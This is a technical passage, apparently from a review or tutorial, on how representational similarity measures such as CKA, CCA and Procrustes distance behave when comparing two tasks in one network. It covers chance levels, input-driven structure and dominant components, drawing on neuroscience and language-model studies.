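In the four-picture example, both tasks use both units, so they occupy the same two-dimensional space and the principal angles are 0. This would be true of any two tasks that each occupy two dimensions, because a layer with two units has only one two-dimensional space. Gallego and colleagues give a similar example with three neurons, where any two planes must intersect, so the first angle is always 0. In a layer of 100 units, keeping 60 components for each task forces at least 20 of the angles to be 0. Principal angles are informative only when the subspaces are small relative to the layer, and even then they need to be compared with the angles expected by chance.

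Both measures describe shared directions, which can differ from shared units. In the layer that stores *a + b* in one unit and *a − b* in the other, suppose only *a* varies in the object task and only *b* in the letter task. The two directions are perpendicular, so the covariance cosine is 0. But silencing either unit halves the signal for both tasks. To predict that effect, we would compare only the diagonals of the covariance matrices, which hold each unit's variance. If *a* and *b* vary equally, the diagonals are identical and their cosine is 1.

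A more serious limitation is that shared activity may have no effect on either task. Suppose unit 1 follows the brightness of the picture under both cues and later layers make no use of it. Unit 2 carries what the object task needs and unit 3 what the letter task needs:

X = [3h, f, 0]
Y = [3h, 0, g]

The covariance cosine and linear CKA are both 0.99. But silencing unit 1 harms neither task, and silencing unit 2 or unit 3 harms only one. Keeping the units matched lets us see where the activity is, but we have to intervene to find out whether the network uses it.

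### The constant offset from the cue

Centring each task separately removes any fixed amount that the cue adds to a unit's activation. Suppose the two tasks' activations are X = P + 1a' and Y = P + 1b', where P is a centred matrix of patterns, 1 is a column of ones, and a and b are the offsets from the two cues. After centring, both matrices equal P, so linear CKA and the covariance cosine are both 1 however far apart a and b are.

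The offset can still determine how the network uses the pattern. For example, unit 1 might carry f under both cues, while unit 2 is always 5 under the object cue and 0 under the letter cue. A unit in the next layer subtracts the second activation from the first and sets any negative result to 0. It responds to half of the pictures under the letter cue but never responds under the object cue, because both 1 − 5 and −1 − 5 are negative. A score computed from the centred matrices is still perfect, even though the object cue has switched off a pathway.

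Real systems have offsets of this kind. In Driscoll and colleagues' network, the two memory tasks have separate stable states. Gallego and colleagues found a direction in motor cortex along which activity differed between one-dimensional and two-dimensional wrist tasks well before the monkey moved.

Leaving out the centring step would not solve the problem, because a large offset makes the dot product between any two pictures large and positive in both tasks, which pushes CKA toward 1 even when the patterns are unrelated. It is better to report the distance between the two tasks' mean activations as a separate number. Gallego and colleagues found their offset by pooling the tasks and subtracting one common mean, which kept the difference between the tasks' means in the data.

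### Comparisons between separate networks

Studies that use these scores on artificial networks often compare separate networks, even when the subject is multitask learning. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports CKA values as low as 0.48 between models trained on one task each, and above 0.84 between models trained on two tasks each. This suggests that training on more tasks makes models more alike, but it doesn't show which units the tasks share within a model. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) reports that the percentage of shared training tasks accounted for 30 percent of the variation in CKA, 40 percent in the Procrustes distance, and 52 percent in a measure designed to compare how activity evolves over time.

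In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks and compared networks that had learned the same task. SVCCA and CKA grouped the networks by architecture and by the nonlinear function in their units. A trained and an untrained network of one type could score as more similar than two trained networks of different types. Two tasks in one network share its architecture, so some of their similarity may have nothing to do with what the network learned.

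### Artificial networks that perform several tasks

*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) uses CKA to compare different navigation tasks at each layer of a single policy network, which chooses an agent's actions. The paper justifies using CKA partly by its robustness to random initialisation. This robustness helps when comparing networks that started from different weights, but tasks run in the same network share the same starting weights.

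Yar, Peiris and colleagues (2026), in *M2Diff*, used CKA inside a medical imaging model. Positron emission tomography (PET) exposes patients to radiation, so the model reconstructs a standard-dose brain scan from a low-dose one with the help of a magnetic resonance (MRI) scan. It is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many steps. It has one branch for the low-dose PET scan and one for the MRI scan, each with its own encoder, which extracts features, and its own decoder, which turns features into an image.

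CKA between the two branches was 0.62 in the shallow encoder layers and lower in the deeper ones. In the decoders, it rose to 0.99 in the last layer. Yar and colleagues concluded that the encoders learn features specific to each kind of scan, while the decoders converge on a shared representation. They also concluded that the values validated their multitask design.

The 0.99 resembles the constructed case in which different units carry the same pattern. The decoders are separate, so silencing the last layer of one would not change the last layer of the other. A high score is also unsurprising because both decoders receive the same fused features and aim at the same target image, and training penalises any difference between their outputs. Even the 0.62 is hard to interpret, since both encoders receive the same noisy image as well as their own scan.

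An experiment in the same paper that did not involve CKA provides better evidence that the branches depend on each other. Yar and colleagues trained a version of the model that did not pass features between the branches. The score on an index of structural similarity to the true scan, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.953 to 0.927, below the 0.934 of a model with only the PET branch. The fused features therefore matter to the result, though retraining a model without them is a different test from ablating them in the finished model.

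### Brains that perform several tasks

Gallego and colleagues used canonical correlations and principal angles together to study motor cortex. They recorded an average of 66 neural units per session and kept the 12 largest principal components for each task, which captured about 73 percent of the variance. The three leading principal angles between tasks averaged 8.4, 11.3 and 15.1 degrees. To estimate the angles expected by chance, they generated artificial data that kept the structure of the activity over time and targets but not the relations among neurons. Angles below 31.0, 38.9 and 44.6 degrees would have been significantly small, so the real subspaces were much closer together than expected by chance.

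They also projected the activity from one task onto the other task's 12 directions, which captured 83 percent as much variance as the first task's own directions did. Removing one task's directions from the cortex would therefore remove roughly 60 percent of the other task's variance.

Gallego and colleagues used canonical correlations to test whether activity follows the same course within the shared directions, because principal angles don't show this. The leading correlations between tasks were considerably higher for neural activity than for muscle activity, which suggests that similar movements alone did not explain the similarity in neural activity. They used the correlations between two halves of the trials from a single task as an upper bound. They concluded that motor cortex produces different movements by combining a well-preserved set of activity patterns.

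A comparison of single units would have missed this. For the wrist tasks, the correlation between each unit's activity in one task and its activity in another averaged only 0.15. This correlation matches both rows and columns, so it is high only when the same unit carries the same pattern in both tasks. It would be 0 in both of the constructed cases. *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions* (2026) similarly ranks each neuron's responses to different grasps and checks whether the order is the same when the monkey performs the grasps and when it watches them. By this criterion, 67 of 240 neurons were consistent.

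Gallego and colleagues tested which shared activity predicted muscle activity, though they did not silence any neurons. The patterns that depended only on time accounted for more neural variance than the patterns related to the target, but predicted muscle activity about 2.5 times less well. Much of the activity that the tasks shared therefore predicted muscle activity poorly.

The directions can also differ while the patterns stay partly alike. Zhao and Schieber recorded premotor neurons that were active both when a monkey grasped an object and when it watched a person do so. Principal angles between the two conditions were only slightly smaller than expected by chance, and two of the three monkeys showed little or no overlap. Canonical correlation analysis still partly aligned the activity, with the three correlations averaging 0.73, 0.54 and 0.39 when the hand began to hold the object.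 The activity patterns for the four objects were related to one another in a partly similar way in both conditions, but they lay along mostly different directions.

The first correlation between grasping and watching, 0.73, is hard to interpret without a baseline. It was 0.88 between two random samples of grasping trials, but only 0.65 between two samples of trials in which the monkey only watched, which is lower than the correlation between the two tasks. Activity during watching varied more from trial to trial, so a low correlation could reflect noise instead of a real difference between tasks. Zhao and Schieber also compared these neurons with others that were active only during grasping. The first correlation was still 0.57, even though the two groups had no neurons in common.

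These studies all select directions by how much the activity varies along them, whereas *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) selects them by their effect on the answer. It studies how a Llama language model adds an offset to a starting concept in a cycle, such as a month. For each task, the researchers searched for directions along which swapping activity between two prompts changes the answer as if the starting concept had changed, and did the same for the offset and the result. They measured the overlap between tasks by averaging the cosines of the principal angles between their directions. The overlap for the result rose around layers 16 to 20, far above the value for random subspaces. The overlaps for the starting concept and the offset were also above chance just before layer 18, where the model performs an important part of the computation. Because the researchers chose the directions by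 intervening on the activity, this overlap is much less likely to come from activity that the model never uses. Establishing functional overlap would still require removing the directions found for one task and measuring the loss on another.

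## How high can a score be when two tasks share only their inputs?

Two tasks that share no mechanisms can still score well above 0, and sometimes exactly 1. One cause is having too few inputs, which makes even unrelated activity look alike. The score can also be high with plenty of inputs, because activity in both tasks depends on the same photographs and reflects their structure, however the network uses it.

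### Too few inputs for the width of the layer

The effect of a shortage of inputs is easiest to see in scores that ignore all invertible linear maps, such as mean CCA. Kornblith and colleagues prove that these scores are uninformative once a layer has as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. Suppose the layer has exactly as many units as inputs, and let X and Y be the two tasks' activation matrices, both invertible. Then Y = X(X⁻¹Y), so the invertible linear map X⁻¹Y turns X into Y. Because the score ignores such maps, it rates the two tasks as a perfect match, whatever the two matrices are.

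With n pictures, every canonical correlation is 1 once n − 1 or more units vary independently in either task, the same problem that arose with the ten class averages. PWCCA changes under linear maps, so the theorem does not cover it, but it is a weighted average of the canonical correlations, so it is also 1. SVCCA avoids the problem only if it keeps far fewer components than there are pictures. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than their training sets have examples.

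Adding pictures lowers the scores gradually. To see how fast, fill X and Y with independent Gaussian random numbers, so that the two tasks have nothing in common, and give each matrix p units and n inputs. The columns of Q_X span a random p-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of patterns. A random pattern of length 1 keeps on average p/n of its squared length when we project it onto that subspace. Q_Y has p such patterns, so

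||Q_Y'Q_X||² ≈ p × p/n,

and dividing by p gives a mean squared CCA of about p/n.

For linear CKA, we need the sizes of three tables. Each of the p² entries of Y'X is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers, and its square averages n. The table X'X has p diagonal entries of about n and roughly p² other entries whose squares average n. Y'Y has the same size as X'X. So

||Y'X||² ≈ np²
||X'X||² ≈ pn² + p²n = np(n + p)
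linear CKA ≈ np² / np(n + p) = p/(n + p).

For a layer of 500 units, the chance levels are:

| Inputs | Mean squared CCA | Mean CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The mean CCA column is the relevant one for SVCCA and PWCCA, because they also average unsquared correlations. SVCCA usually keeps only the top components that together explain 99 percent of the variance. That helps little here, because random activity spreads its variance over so many components that more than 90 percent of them are kept when n is 1,000.

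Real activity is less evenly spread than random numbers, and this lowers the chance level of CKA but not that of CCA. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA over all ways of shuffling the rows of one matrix:

√(PR(X) × PR(Y)) / (n − 1).

Here PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the principal components. It equals the number of components if all have the same variance, and is close to 1 if a single component dominates. Suppose 500 units have a participation ratio of 20 in both tasks. With 1,000 pictures, the chance level of linear CKA is then 0.02, while that of mean squared CCA stays at 0.50 as long as all 500 dimensions have some variance. The width of a layer is the same for every task, but the participation ratio can differ, so the chance level of CKA can be higher for some pairs of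 tasks than for others at the same layer.

### Correcting for chance

The bias in CKA comes largely from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Each diagonal holds every picture's dot product with itself, which is never negative, so the diagonals add to the total even when the tasks are unrelated. Debiased CKA uses Song and colleagues' 2007 estimator of HSIC, which leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the centring to match. Its values can fall below 0, and Shi and colleagues show that they average exactly 0 over all shuffles, with a typical deviation of about 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs. In a shuffled comparison with 25,000 inputs, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports debiased values of at most 0.00054.

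The correction can change a conclusion. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares two image networks with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) of people viewing 720 pictures and magnetoencephalography (MEG) of people viewing 1,854. Ordinary CKA rose steadily through the layers of both networks, and it also rose when the researchers shuffled the brain data so that its rows no longer matched the pictures. The real fMRI scores were only slightly above the shuffled ones, and the MEG scores were no higher at all. Debiased CKA was 0 for shuffled data and slightly positive for fMRI, and it showed no similarity for MEG. Without the shuffled comparison, the rise in ordinary CKA could have been mistaken for evidence about how brains and networks process pictures.

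Scores from brain recordings also have an error in the opposite direction, because the recordings include only a small sample of neurons. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* shows that such sampling lowers both CCA and CKA. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the usual debiased CKA can be arbitrarily small for two perfectly aligned populations when both inputs and neurons are sampled. The paper offers an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling. In an artificial network we can record every unit, so only the sampling of inputs matters.

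Many other scores have no such estimator. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) describes many popular similarity measures as incompatible with unbiased estimation, and proposes a distance whose square can be estimated without bias. A more general remedy is to shuffle the rows and see what the score becomes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a procedure that works for any score. They shuffle the rows of one matrix 200 times, recompute the score each time, and take as a threshold τ the value that unrelated data would exceed at most 5 percent of the time. The calibrated score is

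(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if the score is below τ. With a threshold of 0.34, a CKA of 0.40 becomes 0.09, and a perfect 1 stays at 1. In tests on independent random data, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, the calibrated scores stayed at zero while the raw ones grew with width.

The guarantee requires that the rows be interchangeable if the tasks are unrelated. Time points within a trial are not interchangeable, because neighbouring ones resemble each other. If the rows are time points, we would have to shuffle whole trials and keep the order within each trial.

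Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine a claim that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Some layers in that comparison were eight times wider than the number of inputs, which would give a chance CKA of 0.89 if the activity were Gaussian. Shi and colleagues dispute part of the result. The original analysis took the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the calibration repeated this search in every shuffle. The threshold therefore tends to depend on the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. For one family of language models, this calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85.

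The same difficulty arises when searching a multitask network for the layer where two tasks are most alike. Choosing the layer in advance removes the search. Debiased CKA is probably the better choice for comparing two tasks across layers, because its chance level is 0 at every layer.

### Structure that comes from the pictures

Shuffling removes the accidental similarity, but it also means the two tasks are no longer matched on the same picture. A score above the shuffled level therefore shows only that activity depends on the picture in both tasks, which we already knew.

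In the first layer, shared inputs alone can produce a perfect score. Let P hold the pixels, with one row per picture, and let W hold the first layer's weights from the pixels. The cue adds only a constant to each unit, which centring removes, so before the nonlinear function both tasks have the same matrix, PW with its columns centred. Every score is therefore 1 for any W, including the random weights of an untrained network. The nonlinear function and the later layers can then make the two tasks' activations differ. A score of 1 in the first layer doesn't show that the tasks depend on the same units, since half of those units might feed only the object pathway and the other half only the letter pathway.

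Layers with different weights can score high on the same pictures. If a layer's weights W are random and the layer is wide, WW' is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The layer's Gram matrix, PWW'P', is then close to a multiple of PP', the table of dot products between the pictures in P. Two layers with unrelated random weights therefore both reproduce the pixel similarities between pictures, and linear CKA between the layers is high.

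In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared three networks of the same kind using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network learned the correct classes, another could only memorise the training pictures because their labels were random, and the third was untrained. CKA between the first network and each of the others was relatively high in the early layers. But the networks' filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across a picture, were drastically different in the first two layers. Using linear probes, Davari and colleagues also found that the features were not equally useful for classification.

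*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example of this effect in a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on the large ImageNet collection. Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two random networks from it by adding separate noise to every weight. In the first layer, CKA between the random networks was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on CIFAR-10, though one would expect those two to have much more in common. The comparison used just 20 pictures, which may have raised both values.

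Cui and colleagues then removed the similarities between the pictures themselves by fitting a multiple of the pixel table PP' to each Gram matrix and subtracting it. They computed CKA from what remained. The score fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which puts them in the expected order.

We could make the same correction for two tasks, but its results would be ambiguous. PP' covers only similarities between pixels, so if the activity for both tasks carries a dog's breed and neither task uses it, the correction would leave most of that similarity in place. The correction could also remove too much, because if both tasks depend on the picture's overall brightness, subtracting PP' removes some of the activity that they share and use.

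### Scores that depend on the choice of pictures

The scores also depend on which pictures are used for testing. Suppose a network has learned the object and letter tasks from a balanced set of pictures, with the animal-or-vehicle pattern f on one unit and the vowel-or-consonant pattern g on another. On a balanced test set, f and g are uncorrelated, and all the scores are 0. If instead 90 percent of the animals in the test set appear with vowels and 90 percent of the vehicles with consonants, the correlation between f and g is 0.8, so the canonical correlation rises to 0.8 and linear CKA to 0.64. The network has not changed, and silencing either unit still harms only one task.

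*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for representational similarity analysis (RSA), a close relative of CKA. RSA tabulates the distances between every pair of inputs in each system and correlates the two tables. Dujmović and colleagues built two artificial systems with known and very different rules. One based the similarity of two inputs on the distance between them, and the other on the angle between them. For a set of birds and bicycles, inputs that were close together also lay at small angles, so the two tables were highly correlated. They call this a mimic effect. For a set of dogs and airplanes, close inputs did not reliably lie at small angles, and the correlation was low although the systems had not changed. They call this dependence on the inputs a modulation effect.

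They also report both effects in recordings from monkey and human cortex, and argue that ordinary image collections make these effects likely. Their categories form a hierarchy in which two dogs are more alike than a dog and a bird, and a dog and a bird are more alike than a dog and an airplane. Systems that rely on quite different features can reproduce the same hierarchy.

In trained networks, the choice of images measurably affects CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compares 64 vision models on 23 image collections. CKA varied little across collections for pairs of models whose average was near either end of the range, and much more for pairs in the middle. This is partly because the scale is bounded, so a pair that averages 0.98 has little room to vary. Even so, a middling score for two tasks on one set of images is also weak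 evidence about their score on another. The score is worth computing on at least two sets, including one that balances the two tasks' labels against each other.

### An untrained copy and a control task

To find out how much of a score comes from the pictures and the architecture, we can compute the score on an untrained copy of the network. We keep the layers and cue inputs, reset the weights to random starting values, and run the same pictures under both cues. It is better to use several copies, because random weights vary.

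Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, block by block, and checked whether each pair scored higher than 95 percent of random-network pairs. They made the random networks either by adding large noise to the ImageNet network's weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer. In the first two of eight blocks, nearly all the trained pairs passed on ordinary CKA. By the fourth block, none passed against the noisy networks and 28 percent passed against the shuffled ones, but all passed after the correction for pixel similarity. In the last four blocks, at most 4 percent passed on either version of CKA. The trained networks had learned from different collections of images, so their deeper layers may really have differed. Even so, a raw CKA value from those layers could have looked high without exceeding what random weights would produce.

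For two tasks in one network, an untrained copy will often score close to 1, because the cue is only two inputs among thousands of pixels and changes the activity very little when the weights are random. Training strengthens the cue's influence and may make the activity on the two tasks less similar. Suppose the object and letter tasks score 0.80 at some layer and the untrained copy scores 0.95. Training has then made the activity somewhat less similar, so the 0.80 is not evidence that the network has learned to share processing between the tasks. A trained score above that of the untrained copy is better evidence of learned similarity, though the similar activity may still be on different units.

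The untrained copy cannot account for changes that any training would produce. To account for those, we need a control task that the network learns from the same pictures but that is as unrelated as possible to the object task. One option is to divide the pictures into two random groups and train the network to report the group under a third cue. This resembles the random labels in Davari and colleagues' comparison, but here a single network learns all the tasks. The network can only memorise the groups, so we have to measure all three tasks on pictures from the training set.

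Suppose the object task scores 0.80 with the letter task. If it scores 0.78 with the control task, very little of the 0.80 is specific to objects and letters. If it scores 0.30 with the control, the pictures, the architecture and training in general cannot easily explain the 0.80. But the control task may also share machinery with the object task. Memorising pictures could well use the same edge detectors as naming objects, and subtracting the control's score would then hide some functional overlap. We can check this by silencing units that the object task needs and measuring how much performance on the control task drops.

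## How far do a few dominant dimensions decide the score?

A control task cannot correct for how a score weights the components of the activity. In linear CKA, a single component that varies far more than the rest can push the score close to 1 or 0. Canonical correlations avoid this problem, but they give full weight to components that may be noise.

### One large component and nine small ones

Suppose the object task's activity X and the letter task's activity Y each have ten uncorrelated components, the first with a variance of 100 and the other nine with a variance of 1 each. The first component follows the same pattern over the pictures in both tasks, perhaps their brightness. The nine small components of Y are uncorrelated with everything in X, and there are enough pictures to make chance similarity negligible.

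Linear CKA weights each match between two tasks' components by the product of their variances. Suppose each task has one component with variance 100 and nine with variance 1, and only the large components match. That match contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000. Each task's norm is √(100² + 9 × 1²) = √10,009, and dividing by the product of the two norms gives a score of 10,000 / 10,009 = 0.999. The small components hold 8 percent of each task's variance but only 0.09 percent of the sum of squared variances, so their mismatch lowers the score by less than 0.001.

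The canonical correlations are one 1 and nine 0s, so mean CCA is 0.10.

PWCCA weights each direction roughly by its standard deviation. If each component has its own unit and the canonical directions follow the components, the first weight is 10, the other nine are 1 each, and the score is 10/19 = 0.53. However, the nine zero correlations are equal, so any rotation of those nine directions is an equally valid solution. A random rotation changes their weights and lowers PWCCA to about 0.31.

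The SVCCA score depends almost entirely on the variance threshold. The first component explains 91.7 percent of the variance, so a 90 percent threshold keeps only that component and gives a score of 1.00. A 95 percent threshold keeps five components and gives 0.20, and the usual 99 percent threshold keeps nine and gives 0.11.

Now suppose the tasks share the nine small components and differ in the large one. Nearly every score reverses:

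| Measure | Only the large component shared | Only the nine small ones shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Mean CCA | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| PWCCA, directions along the components | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA, 90 percent threshold | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SVCCA, 99 percent threshold | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 0.17 | 1.83 |

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a similar reversal for noise. Adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers their linear CKA to at most roughly √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of inputs. With ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.10.

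The Procrustes distance also depends on the large component, though less strongly than CKA does, and the gap between the two measures grows with the number of small components. If each task has 500 small components instead of nine, and none are shared, the large component holds only a sixth of the variance. The squared Procrustes distance is then 1.67 out of a maximum of 2, but linear CKA is still 0.95.

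### Deleting the small components of a real layer

Ding and colleagues tested whether the scores change when small components are removed from BERT, a 2018 language model with 768 units per layer. They deleted the last layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and measured the distance between the reduced activations and the original ones. They also trained a linear probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Its accuracy on the full layer was 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

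The three distances have different scales, so Ding and colleagues compared each one with its average between networks trained from different random seeds (different starting weights). They called a deletion detectable once the distance exceeded that average.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55 percent | 75 percent |
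| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85 percent | 70 percent |
| Linear CKA | 97 percent | 63 percent |

CKA registered the damage only when about 23 of the 768 components remained and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The formula explains why. Between a matrix and a copy with some components deleted, linear CKA is

√(sum of squared variances kept / sum of squared variances in the original).

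In the ten-component example, deleting all nine small components still leaves a CKA of 0.9996.

Deleting the smallest components first puts CKA at a disadvantage, because it weights components by variance and so is least sensitive to losing the smallest ones. The test still matters because those components carried information about sentiment. But BERT may not have used that information, and the test compared a layer with a copy of itself that had components removed, not one task with another.

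### The opposite fault

Giving every direction equal weight causes a different error. Ding and colleagues compared every layer of one BERT network with every layer of another that differed only in its random seed, and averaged the results over five such pairs. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the other network from layers 4 and 10 of the same one, and Procrustes could distinguish layers that were four or five apart.

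Their explanation is that a new seed mostly changes the minor components, while the layers of a single network largely preserve them. PWCCA reduces the influence of small components, but apparently not enough. Some of its sensitivity to the seed may be justified, though, because that sensitivity partly tracked real differences in behaviour in a later test by Ding and colleagues.

Two tasks in one network run through the same weights, so they may share many minor components that neither task uses. Counting these components could therefore make the tasks look too similar, even though counting minor components makes two separate networks look too different.

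The strongest evidence for weighting by variance is still the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, in which linear CKA scored 99.3 percent, while PWCCA and both versions of SVCCA scored between 9.9 and 15.1 percent. Linear regression, which uses the variances of only one of the two layers, scored 45.4 percent. But weighting alone was not enough, since HSIC, which weights components the same way as CKA but lacks its normalisation, scored only 22.2 percent.

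The high-variance dimensions also tended to be the ones these image networks shared. In the layer just before the output, two networks trained from different seeds shared about ten of them, the same as the number of classes they had learned to recognise.

In Transformers, where this advantage largely disappeared, PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points recorded in each sublayer. The gap was widest after the residual connection, which adds a sublayer's input to its output. PWCCA scored 87.0 percent there and linear CKA 73.6 percent. RBF CKA reached 98.1 percent at the same point with one choice of bandwidth, so a few very large activations may not explain the gap. The experiment did not examine the cause.

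### Two tasks with a large input in common

For two tasks in one network, the large component is likely to come from the pictures. Suppose brightness moves many units strongly under both cues, and the network identifies objects and letters from the nine small components of X and Y. If the tasks share s of these nine, then

linear CKA = (10,000 + s) / 10,009.

The score rises from 0.9991 when the tasks share none of them to 1 when they share all nine. Going from no functional overlap to full overlap therefore changes the score by less than a thousandth of the scale. Ranking many pairs of tasks by CKA would mostly order them by small differences in how the large component behaves.

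Mean CCA would separate these cases, rising from 0.10 to 1.00. But it would rise just as much if the nine components only carried information from the photographs that no later layer used. Choosing between the scores means guessing whether small components matter in that layer, because the activations alone don't show whether they do.

The covariance cosine keeps the units matched, but it doesn't help here because it also squares the variances. If brightness lies along the same direction in both tasks and the nine small components lie along separate directions, the cosine is also 0.999. Principal angles have the same strengths and weaknesses as canonical correlations.

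### Very large activations in language models

Activity in large language models can be far more uneven than in the ten-component example. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured the average absolute activation of every unit in five models. The strongest unit was 32 to 83 times as strong as the median one. If one unit is 50 times as strong as another and its standard deviation is also 50 times as large, it has 2,500 times the variance and counts 6.25 million times as much in linear CKA.

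Yang and colleagues asked whether CKA could show which layers to pair in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Before distillation, CKA between the middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B averaged 0.98 and hardly varied across layer pairs. Yet the smaller model solved 24.5 percent of a set of mathematics problems, while the larger one solved 82.9 percent.

Two models could represent a problem similarly and differ in what they do next, so that gap alone doesn't prove the score wrong. Removing the strongest 1 percent of units in each model, 20 in the smaller and 25 in the larger, gave better evidence. The most similar layers then tended to be at closer relative depths. A related measure, the cosine between the larger model's activations and the smaller model's after mapping them into the same space, fell from 0.88 to 0.29.

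These were two separate networks. Two tasks in one network have the same units available, so very large activations may well occur in the same units for both tasks. Two closely related models in the study shared 93 percent of their strongest units.

Some of these activations occur at fixed positions, especially the first token (piece of text). *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging activations over all the tokens of a word or phrase gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. Leaving out the first token solved the problem.

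Centring would partly protect CKA in that situation, because it removes the first token's contribution if that contribution is the same in every average. It doesn't fully remove it when texts differ in length, since averaging over more tokens dilutes the first one more, or when each row of the activation matrix is a single token. Suppose every text in both tasks has 50 tokens, and one unit has an activation of 100 on the first token and 0 on all the others, so that it only distinguishes first tokens from the rest. Its variance is 100² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 196. If each task also has 1,000 components with a variance of 1, and the tasks share none of them, linear CKA is still 196² / (196² + 1,000) = 0.97.

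Models may not need the dimensions that dominate their similarity scores. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that between one and five "rogue" dimensions drove most of the variation in similarity between tokens in language models. Removing just one of them often changed which tokens were most alike. The models' behaviour depended much less on these dimensions, which seemed to serve a few narrow functions related to things like punctuation and position.

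The training experiments of Yang and colleagues give a reason not to treat the strongest units as mere measurement error. When the researchers left these units out of the activations that a smaller model had to imitate, the smaller model's final accuracy fell from 11.3 to 5.6 percent. When the smaller model was also trained on the larger model's next-token predictions, leaving the units out lowered its accuracy from 55.6 to 45.3 percent. This shows that the units were useful as a training target, which is a different test from ablating them in a finished model.

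Changing the architecture may not remove the dominant dimensions either. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes language models with 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for the answer. The models still developed the large first-token activation inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the activation larger.

### Ways to limit the effect

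The most informative remedy is to report the match for each component. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* puts the squared correlations between each component of X and each component of Y in a table. Printing this table before weighting it by variance shows which components produce the score. In the ten-component example, the table would contain a single 1 and 99 zeros.

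Components with nearly equal variances can rotate into one another, which makes individual entries unstable. Kornblith and colleagues avoid matching components one to one by multiplying Y's Gram matrix by the pattern of each component of X. If the pattern is also strong in Y, the product is a long vector that points in nearly the same direction as the pattern. In the example, the multiplication changes only the length of the brightness pattern and gives zero for each of the other nine patterns.

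In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) analysed the brain activity of eight people who viewed photographs of scenes. They used a form of CCA to split what the responses had in common into separate dimensions, and then related these to coarse features of the scenes.

A second remedy is to remove the dominant dimensions before computing the score. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Perturbations Propagate*, which used CKA to compare a language model's activity on clean and corrupted versions of the same text. They ranked the units by their variance on the clean text and removed the top five from both matrices. For two tasks, it would be fairer to rank the units by their variance in the activity pooled across both, because a unit may be dominant in only one task.

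Removing units may not remove a dominant principal component. Five units can hold most of a first-token activation, but a brightness component may extend over hundreds. In the ten-component example, we would have to subtract the shared component itself, which lowers CKA from 0.999 to 0. Removing dominant components also raises the participation ratio, here from 1.2 to 9 in each task. The chance level of ordinary CKA rises by the same factor, so we should use the debiased version or shuffle the rows again.

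*All Bark and No Bite* recommends standardisation, which gives every unit the same variance. This limits the influence of any single unit, but a component shared by many units can still dominate the score. For two tasks in one network, standardising each task separately would also erase differences in how strongly the tasks drive a unit. Dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation across both tasks combined keeps those differences.

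With SVCCA, we should at least report scores at several thresholds and the number of components each one keeps. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in language models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two components were enough to explain 50 to 90 percent of the variance in those layers, while models without such activations needed hundreds. With the same threshold, SVCCA could therefore compare a single pair of components in one model and most of the activity in another. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* avoids this by always keeping ten components, though ten is also arbitrary. Varying the threshold may not give a right answer either. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on their image networks, and none recovered the order of the layers.

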